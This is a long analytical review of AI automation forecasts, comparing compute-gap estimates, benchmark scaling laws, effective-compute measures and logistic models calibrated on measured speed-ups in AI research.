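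For differences between tasks, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's projections of how GPT models would score on various benchmarks with more compute. In these projections, reaching 90% on the hardest benchmark took about 4 or 5 orders of magnitude more compute than on the easiest, depending on the shape of the projected curve. Davidson reduced this to 3, partly because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training task. He then added 2 because benchmark designers choose tests that suit current models, whereas real jobs vary more. No data support the figure of 2, which makes up two-fifths of his final estimate of 5 orders of magnitude.

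Training methods also differ in how much compute they need. AlphaStar, which learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error), had about as many parameters as the early language model GPT-1 but took more than 10,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need reinforcement learning and others don't, this alone could make the gap wider than 4 orders of magnitude.

Data on human brain size suggest a narrower gap. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume and IQ that a brain 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 increases of 10%, or roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Making an AI model ten times larger would take about 100 times the training compute, or 2 orders of magnitude, because larger models also need more data. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience, so a comparison with human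 learning would give only 1 order of magnitude. The extrapolation is weak because it relies on a pattern among people whose brains differ far less than tenfold in size.

Comparisons between species give an even wider range of estimates. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If this difference separates AI that can do 20% of tasks from AI that can do all of them, the gap is 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. The same reasoning applied to rats gives 4 to 6 orders of magnitude.

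Horizon length, by contrast, suggests a wide gap. If the easiest 20% of tasks need training with a horizon of 10 seconds and the hardest need a horizon of a month, the second horizon is about 260,000 times as long, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Davidson gives this argument little weight unless T is very high, because he doubts that horizon length is a useful concept.

The last argument is that firms may struggle to automate only part of a job. In Davidson's toy example, there are 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and a firm can't start automating a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks in random order, a typical job reaches that point when AI has learned about 89 of the 100. AI would then have little effect on jobs until it was close to automating nearly all of them.

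| Evidence | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Davidson's weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement T | Upper limit | 5 |
| Weakness of existing systems | Upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | About 3 | 2 |
| Human brains | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

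Davidson's overall judgement is 4, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. This is close to what the weights imply, though he didn't calculate it from them. If horizon length is counted as 5 and human brains as 2.5, the weighted average of the five numerical estimates is 4.2, and the difficulty of partial automation would lower it somewhat.

The low estimates come from brain comparisons, which treat ability as a single scale. Davidson points out that this is a problem, because a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and someone with an IQ of 45 can't. Machines may do a fifth of all work long before they are generally capable, because they are unusually good at that work. This makes a gap below 2 hard to believe, while the brain comparisons are his main reason to doubt a gap much above 5.

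This kind of evidence can support a range for the gap, but it can't establish the slope of the automation function. A tenfold increase in compute raises the share of tasks AI can do by 80 percentage points if the gap is 1, but by only 10 if the gap is 8. To measure the slope, researchers would have to find that share at two or more levels of compute, and Davidson's evidence includes no such measurements.

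### What changes when T is lower

The limits on the gap tighten as T falls. If T is 10^30 FLOP, it is only 3 orders of magnitude above the 10^27 FLOP that Davidson thought too little to automate 20% of tasks, and his best guess for the gap drops to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. If T is 10^38 FLOP or more, his best guess rises to 5 or 6, partly because the hardest tasks would then probably need long horizons.

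In Davidson's simulations, lowering the median T from 10^36 to 10^31 brought the median date of full automation forward by ten years, but it changed the late dates far more than the early ones. The 90th percentile fell from 2100 or later to 2054, while the 10th percentile moved only from 2029 to 2027. The 90th percentile for the time from 20% to 100% automation fell from 12.5 years to 6.1. A low T therefore matters most to people who expect a slow transition, because it makes one unlikely.

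Faster growth in compute makes disagreements about T less important for dates. Compute takes almost 13 years to grow by five orders of magnitude at 2.5-fold growth a year, but less than five years at twelvefold growth.

### Kokotajlo's rerun

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped build the AI Futures Project's model, already believed that T was about 3 × 10^29. When Davidson's model came out, he ran it with T set to that value, the gap set to 2 orders of magnitude, and the productivity of software research set to twice what Davidson had assumed. In the simulation, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028.

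So far these dates look more accurate than those in Davidson's best-guess scenario, where AI can't do 20% of cognitive tasks until the 2030s. The 2.5% estimate for late 2024 is close to Kokotajlo's 4%, although it too is a guess. Anthropic's figure of 26% for research and development led by Claude is near the predicted 32%, but it comes from a single company and measures work led by AI, while the prediction is for a share of tasks weighted by value. The prediction for 2028 can't be checked yet.

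Even if the percentages are right, they don't confirm Kokotajlo's inputs. On Davidson's curve with a gap of 2, going from 4% to 32% takes about 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about 3.6-fold growth a year for two years. But at the twelvefold rate, compute grew by about 2.2 orders of magnitude in that time, so fitting the same percentages would require a gap of about 3.9, almost exactly Davidson's figure. If the systems of late 2024 were at 10^27 effective FLOP, T for research tasks would then be about 10^32.4, well above Kokotajlo's value and well below Davidson's. The result is sensitive to the starting share. If AI could do 1% of research tasks in 2024, the gap would be 3.4 and T about 10^32, while a share of 10% would give a gap of 5.6 and a T near 10^34.

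## Benchmark data: how capability rises with training compute

*GATE* and Davidson's model use curves based largely on convenience and analogy. Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers, come closer to measurement. Thousands of AI models have been tested on the same benchmarks, and researchers can estimate the training compute for many of them.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

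Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. During post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, it learns to follow instructions, write code and work through problems.

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over text it hasn't seen. GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In natural logarithms, that means a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. The lowest possible loss is above zero because text is never fully predictable, but nobody knows how far above.

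For a given training recipe, loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Researchers often use compute to predict the loss, or something close to it, and then use that to predict a benchmark score. For Llama 3, for example, Meta first related training compute to the probability the model gave to the correct answers, then fitted an S-curve from that probability to the share of questions answered correctly.

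The second step bends the curve because a score has a floor and a ceiling, and because many answers need several things to go right. Suppose a question takes 20 steps, the model gets each step wrong 20% of the time, and each tenfold increase in compute halves that error rate. The chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and 88%. Although the error rate falls steadily, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Differences in difficulty between questions spread the curve over a wider range of compute.

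Going through the loss has a cost, since errors in the first step carry over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict the score directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score corrected for lucky guesses, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This formula also gives an S-curve. Near the top of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining errors, as in Korinek and Suh's Pareto distribution. This pattern is partly an assumption, because the formula allows the score to reach 100% with unlimited compute.

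Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. The forecasts are good, but they extend less than one order of magnitude, and the largest run used about a thousandth of the compute of *GATE*'s starting run. The automation function has to cover about ten orders of magnitude beyond that starting run.

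The same experiments show that when a model can try a coding problem several times, extra attempts help more if the model was trained with more compute. *GATE* uses the same exchange rate between training and inference compute at every scale, but on these coding problems the rate depends on how much training the model has had.

### What a given budget can buy

Most models in use have gone through post-training, and two models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate how high a developer can expect to score with a given pretraining budget and good current post-training. They combine about 5,000 existing model evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own, covering six benchmarks and releases from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they fit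 the curve that 98% of models fall below:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and L is the height of the rise. b is constrained to be at least zero, so the boundary never falls as compute grows. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 56% for broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 54% for hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) and 42% for graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

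Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by dividing the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting each boundary on one period and checking it against the next. If a boundary still holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. They then evaluated 2,400 models missing from the original data, some released as late as March 2026, and the old boundaries mostly held.

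Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the boundary set by earlier ones. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics between the earliest and latest releases in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of these gains reflect greater training compute, since developers now train small models on far more text. Under the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The mathematics boundary moved mainly at high levels of training compute.

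The test is less demanding than it sounds, because even a flat line that ignores compute misses the 98% target by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The main test also compares neighbouring periods over the same range of compute, so it supports the S-curve within that range but can't confirm it for amounts of compute nobody has yet used.

### Measuring effective compute

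Calculating effective compute requires an estimate of how much algorithms have improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this improvement as a leftward shift of the whole curve of capability against compute, so that a developer reaches the same capability with less compute. But models reach the top of an individual benchmark within a year or two, which is too short a time to measure the shift.

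In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, such that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The capabilities then follow a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

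capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

A rise in b represents better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates k by comparing models of different sizes that share one training recipe. The average is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

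That sixfold figure depends on only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation gives k = 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain. Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a twentyfold yearly gain, and Epoch AI can't explain the difference. The full range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50 times.

The blog post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests an even higher estimate. A commenter objects that the result comes mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models look like huge improvements by comparison.

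Training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives a 90% error band of a factor of 3 for well-documented models and a factor of 31 for speculative cases such as GPT-4. When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI may infer the compute from benchmark scores. It advises researchers to exclude those entries when studying how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

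Anthropic has said that outsiders overestimated the compute used to train its models. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The forum user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

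### Where the frontier stands in late 2026

*GATE* begins with a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025. Projecting this to December 2026, about 1.9 years later, requires two multipliers, one for physical compute and one for algorithms.

If the best models now take about 10^26 FLOP, physical compute has only doubled. The largest run may have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it is about five times as large. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than other developers, so its rivals' best models may have needed more compute. 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable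 upper limit. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an estimate that a run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 chips.

For algorithms, sixfold progress a year gives 6^1.9, or about 30. Threefold progress gives 8, and twentyfold gives 300.

| Largest run, late 2026 (FLOP) | Growth in physical compute | Algorithmic progress per year | Gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP, 2025 algorithms |
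|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | 3-fold | 8 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 6-fold | 30 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 20-fold | 300 | 3 × 10^28 |
| 10^27 | 20 | 6-fold | 30 | 3 × 10^28 |

The capability scale provides a check. Epoch AI found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, or 1.05 units over 1.9 years. With k = 0.168, that gain corresponds to a 500-fold increase in effective compute, to about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. If physical compute only doubled, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 250, or about 18-fold a year. So either the largest runs used well over 10^26 FLOP, algorithms improved much faster than sixfold a year, or capabilities fell behind their earlier trend.

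The last of these is unlikely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). A fair estimate for the frontier in late 2026 is therefore about 10^28 effective FLOP with 2025 algorithms, and anything from 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 is plausible. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because of the recent acceleration.

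On *GATE*'s default line, the first new automation requires a training run of 10^28.1. The central estimate is just below that, so the automatable share is still at its initial 10%. At the upper end of the range, the share would be 32%.

Davidson's curve uses 2020 algorithms, so the estimate has to include five more years of software progress. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, 10^28 FLOP is equivalent to 10^30.4 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, enough for AI to automate about 3% of cognitive tasks. If it grew sixfold a year, the equivalent is 10^31.9 FLOP and the share is 19%. Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress alone therefore moves the estimate from about 3% to nearly Davidson's 20% mark.

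### Can one multiplier stand for all algorithmic progress?

A single multiplier implies that better algorithms help equally with every task. If the multiplier is sixfold a year, each of Zhang and colleagues' boundaries should move left by about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Their test of neighbouring periods could miss a shift of 0.2 per quarter, but a full year's shift should be visible in the newer models. Only the mathematics boundary clearly moved left. For the open models in the data, algorithmic progress seems to have been large in mathematics and small in areas that depend more on stored knowledge. If so, a multiplier averaged over benchmarks will understate progress on some kinds of work and overstate it on others.

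The gain from an innovation can also vary with scale, as may have happened with the Transformer. Epoch AI assumes that innovations raise b and do not change k, but says it has too little data to test this. If an innovation instead raised k from 0.168 to 0.20 and had no effect at 10^22 FLOP, it would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.4 at 10^24 FLOP, 5.8 at 10^26 and 14 at 10^28.

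Post-training causes a different problem, because it can raise capability without changing the loss at all. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the same method as the capability scale above. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
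| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. These models scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5, with much better pretraining, scored only 10 points higher. The relationship between loss and score therefore changes whenever developers find better ways to get more from a pretrained model, including methods that use more inference compute per answer.

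Progress on the two measures has also sped up at different times. The best index score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then began to fall about seven times as fast, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. The acceleration in loss may be partly an artefact, since the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period. But if it is real, most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came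 from post-training, and pretraining has since become a major source again. An average rate over those years therefore combines two processes that may not continue at the same pace.

The multiplier also depends on physical compute. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as a result of compute investment. If so, slower growth in physical compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecast that holds software progress at sixfold a year would be too optimistic. Some engineering work doesn't show up in the multiplier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of keeping ever larger clusters of chips busy. Without that work, larger training runs would waste much of their compute, but measured efficiency stays flat if chips run at the same percentage of their maximum speed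 every year.

Effective compute is still useful for comparing models a year or two apart, where these errors are modest. Estimates of T apply the same multiplier across many orders of magnitude and to every kind of work, which the benchmark data can't support.

### Why a score is not a share of tasks

An S-curve in benchmark scores isn't evidence for a logistic automation function, because the two curves describe different things. The position and steepness of a benchmark's curve depend on which questions its designers chose. For example, a model with a capability of 2 on Epoch AI's scale scores 95% on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and 5% on one with difficulty 3, if both have a slope of 3. A year of progress adds 0.55 units of capability and raises the scores to 99% and 21%, gains of 4 and 16 points. Neither gain measures how fast AI takes over work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*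 that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so even a straight line on the capability scale may not represent steady progress.

Average scores also don't show how reliably a model answers each question. A score of 80% could mean that the model always succeeds on four-fifths of the questions, or that it succeeds on every question four times out of five. A firm could automate most of the work in the first case and perhaps none of it in the second. Estimating the automation function requires knowing the compute at which a model becomes reliable enough at each task, which a benchmark average doesn't show.

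Benchmarks also cover a narrow part of the economy. Epoch AI's collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it weights questions equally, regardless of the economic value of the answers. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that most benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check. At work, tasks depend on one another and on other people, goals may change partway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. Tests built from real occupational tasks avoid some of these problems. Even a perfect score on today's benchmarks would not show what share of wages is paid for work that no benchmark tests.

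## AI research work: fitting a logistic curve to measured speed-ups

AI's contribution to work is easiest to measure in AI research. AI companies log which tasks their staff hand over to models and whether the models finish them. The staff also get new systems before anyone else and have strong reasons to use them, so the gap between what AI can do and what it does in practice should be smaller than in an insurance office, for example.

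The figures for AI research don't represent the whole economy, because developers train their models heavily on code, which makes up much of the research, and the work has almost no physical component. Davidson already set the compute thresholds for research below those for other tasks. AI research also needs computers for experiments, so plentiful AI labour speeds it up less than one might expect.

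### From a speed-up to a share

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, connects the automated share to the pace of work. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

This is the formula for minimum output in Davidson's model. Solving for f gives f = 1 − 1/speed-up, so a team that works 1.6 times as fast has automated 37.5% of its work. The odds of automation, f/(1−f), equal the speed-up minus one.

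Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this rule in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. The model consists of two equations:

S′ = [L/(1−f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v × (ln(C×S) − ln E)))

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, L is the number of human researchers, and C is compute. People do only the tasks AI can't, so each remaining task gets L/(1−f) of labour. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β determines how much harder further improvements become. With β = 0.5, the same research effort produces a tenth of the percentage growth once software is 100 times as efficient.

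The second equation, the automation function, is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C×S. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of AI research, and v sets the steepness. Raising the automatable share from 50% to 73%, an increase of one logit (one unit of log-odds), requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v). Each further logit requires the same factor.

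Combined with Amdahl's law, the curve has a simple meaning:

speed-up − 1 = (C×S/E)^v

The gain from AI is thus a power law in effective compute. If 1/v is in the middle of Kwa's range, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the gain by about 2.2.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Automated share, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
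| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part in research, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa calls these "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

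The date depends mainly on current growth rates. Software progress and compute growth together raise effective compute 13-fold a year. If that continued, a curve with the middle value of 1/v would climb from 37.5% to 99% in 5.7 years, by autumn 2031. Automation speeds up this growth only slightly because labour's exponent, α, is small. With α = 0.2, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 75% doubles the labour on each remaining task but increases research output by only 15%.

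Kwa assumed that AI never does all the research, that more output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and that AI gains no separate, superhuman skill at choosing experiments. These assumptions all delay automation. The automation date is most sensitive to β and 1/v. Raising β to 0.9 moves it only to 2034, and it falls after 2036 only when both parameters are high.

The curve is wide compared with those in the growth models. Going from 20% to 99% automation takes 3.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the steep end of Kwa's range, 7.4 in the middle, and 10.9 at the shallow end. Davidson's best guess was 4 for going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. Kwa's dates are still earlier than Davidson's because AI starts much further up the curve.

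The benchmark evidence puts the January 2026 frontier at very roughly 10^27 effective FLOP with 2025 algorithms. If AI could automate 37.5% of research at that time, the middle curve reaches 50% at 10^27.6, 95% at 10^31.3 and 99% at 10^33.3. At 10^27.6, *GATE*'s default line is still at its starting value, with AI able to automate 10% of all tasks.

### Calibrating the curve from two dates

Two measurements of the speed-up determine both parameters of the logistic curve. Suppose AI sped up research 1.6-fold at the start of 2026, which implies it could automate 37.5% of research tasks, and that it could automate at most 20% a year earlier. If we use 20% for the earlier share, the odds rose from 0.25 to 0.6, a factor of 2.4, or 0.876 logits. If effective compute grew 45-fold in that year, each logit required about 1.9 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

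At 95% automation, the odds are 19. Going from odds of 0.6 to 19 is an increase of 3.46 logits, which would take 3.9 years at this pace, or 6.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. AI would then automate 95% of research at the end of 2029 and 99% in late 2031.

If growth stays constant, the 45-fold figure affects the amount of compute needed to reach 95%, but not the number of years. With the 13-fold growth in Kwa's inputs, the same two shares imply that 95% is only 4.4 orders of magnitude away. The 45-fold figure gives a 1/v of 4.3, just outside Kwa's range, while 13-fold growth gives 2.9, near the middle. An error in measuring algorithmic progress therefore changes the compute required across the whole upper part of the automation function, even if the dates stay the same.

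Small changes in the two shares matter a great deal:

| Speed-up, start of 2026 | Share, start of 2025 | Years from 2026 to 95% | Orders of magnitude, at 45-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 20% | 14.1 | 23 |
| 1.6 | 30% | 10.3 | 17 |
| 1.6 | 20% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.6 | 10% | 2.0 | 3.4 |

All the speed-ups in this table are within the range Kwa considers plausible for January 2026. The 1.6 came from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that AI was as useful as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The group later corrected it to 1.8, and that change alone makes the 95% date more than a year earlier.

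Two points also can't show that the curve is logistic. Log-linear and Pareto curves can pass through 20% and 37.5% just as well:

| Curve | October 2026 | January 2028 | Years from 2026 to 95% | Years from 2026 to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 52% | 73% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Logistic | 55% | 78% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Pareto | 49% | 62% | 10.2 | 16.8 |

Kwa chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. He also finds it intuitive that, past the halfway mark, each step in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. The Pareto curve has that property throughout, so this is no reason to prefer the logistic. Data from before 2025 can't be used to choose between the curves either, because AI automated so little research then. In October 2026 the curves were only about six percentage points apart. By January 2028 they would imply speed-ups of 3.6,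 4.5 and 2.6, differences large enough to detect with good measurements.

### Which speed-up?

"Speed-up" can mean that someone finishes a task faster, that a team does more useful work, or that AI improves faster. Amdahl's law gives a different automated share for each.

In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The speed-up implies that AI had automated 67% of their work, while the gain in value implies 29% to 50%. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which are worth less than their usual work.

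The survey provides a second calibration. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. These gains imply shares of 23%, 50% and 60%. The odds more than triple in the first year but rise by only half in the second. AI would reach 95% in the summer of 2028 at the first year's pace, or in mid-2033 at the second year's. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, and respondents may have been cautious in their forecast.

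Experiments would be better than surveys, but they have their own problems. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Amdahl's law converts that slowdown into an automated share of minus 25%. The formula gives a negative share because it leaves out the time people spend instructing AI and checking its output. METR (2026) has since had problems with selection and compliance in such trials, and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

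Code output is another possible measure of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that AI coding agents probably more than doubled the output of a researcher there. If coding is half the job and other work stays the same, a standard production function gives a speed-up of √8, or 2.8, which implies an automated share of 65%. If AI-written code is also 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the speed-up falls to 2.1 and the share to 52%.

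This analysis conflicts with Kwa's earlier model. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all and coding was half the work, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because everything else would hold them back. An eightfold increase suggests either some substitution or a lot of nearly worthless code. With substitution, a given speed-up implies a smaller automated share. The formula for maximum output in Davidson's model shows by how much, where a lower ρ means less substitution:

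| Speed-up | No substitution (Amdahl) | ρ = −2 (AI Futures Project) | ρ = −0.5 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 27% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| 12 | 92% | 81% | 56% |

Anthropic staff reported an average 12-fold speed-up with the company's most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The article covers METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's data over 11 weeks and found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

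Progress depends on compute as well as labour, so a given speed-up in progress requires a larger increase in labour. Suppose AI made Anthropic's algorithmic research 1.5 times as productive. If labour were the only input, AI would have automated 33% of the work. The AI Futures Project assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, which gives 56%. If the exponent on labour, α, were 0.2, which is typical of Kwa's inputs, the share would be 87%.

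That last figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's assumption of 25% to 50% automation in January 2026, since in his model even 50% would have sped up research by only 15%. Either AI automated research at Anthropic very quickly, labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or much of the acceleration has another cause.

Other causes are plausible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. Outsiders can't check METR's attribution,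 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

### Going through the time horizon

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project first converts effective compute into a time horizon on METR's coding tasks. It then assumes a horizon at which AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A logistic curve gives the share of coding that AI can automate before that milestone. The project models "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and experiments, separately.

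The logistic curve levels off at 105% by default instead of 100%, so it reaches 100% at the point where an ordinary logistic would be at 95%. Coding therefore becomes fully automated at a definite level of compute, instead of approaching full automation without ever reaching it. In the calibration above, this takes about four years. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

The forecast also depends on how much partial automation is assumed to speed up research. The model's central date for a superhuman coder is about five years later than in the group's earlier model, and about two of those years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before that milestone. The earlier model assumed that AI halfway to the milestone, in orders of magnitude of compute, would produce half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. A programming error had raised the intermediate values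 further.

The most influential parameter is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how the effective compute needed to double the time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. Every doubling takes the same amount if the factor is 1, but if it is below 1, each takes less than the last and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute. Kwa reports that this factor alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, which is one reason he left time horizons out of his own model.

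The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose AI's horizon is 27 hours in November 2026, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. Suppose also that AI can do all coding once its horizon reaches 100 working years, or 200,000 hours. The horizon would have to double just under 13 times to reach that level.

| Growth factor | Time to a 100-year horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
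| 0.9 | 2.2 years | Early 2029 |
| 1 | 3.9 years | Late 2030 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 years | Early 2034 |

The required horizon is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, asks whether a month might be enough or it takes 100 years. With a month, or 167 hours, the dates in all three rows would fall in the second half of 2027. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate measured speed-ups in coding, if good studies existed for every six months of the past few years. But as the calibration shows, speed-ups narrow the range only if researchers can measure them accurately.

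### Time horizons and compute

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure based on how long skilled people took to complete a set of tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* relates that trend to compute. In its model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also take compute. Since both compute and the horizon had grown at steady rates, the horizon must be a power of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms, the same slowdown reduces the horizon's growth rate by about 45%.

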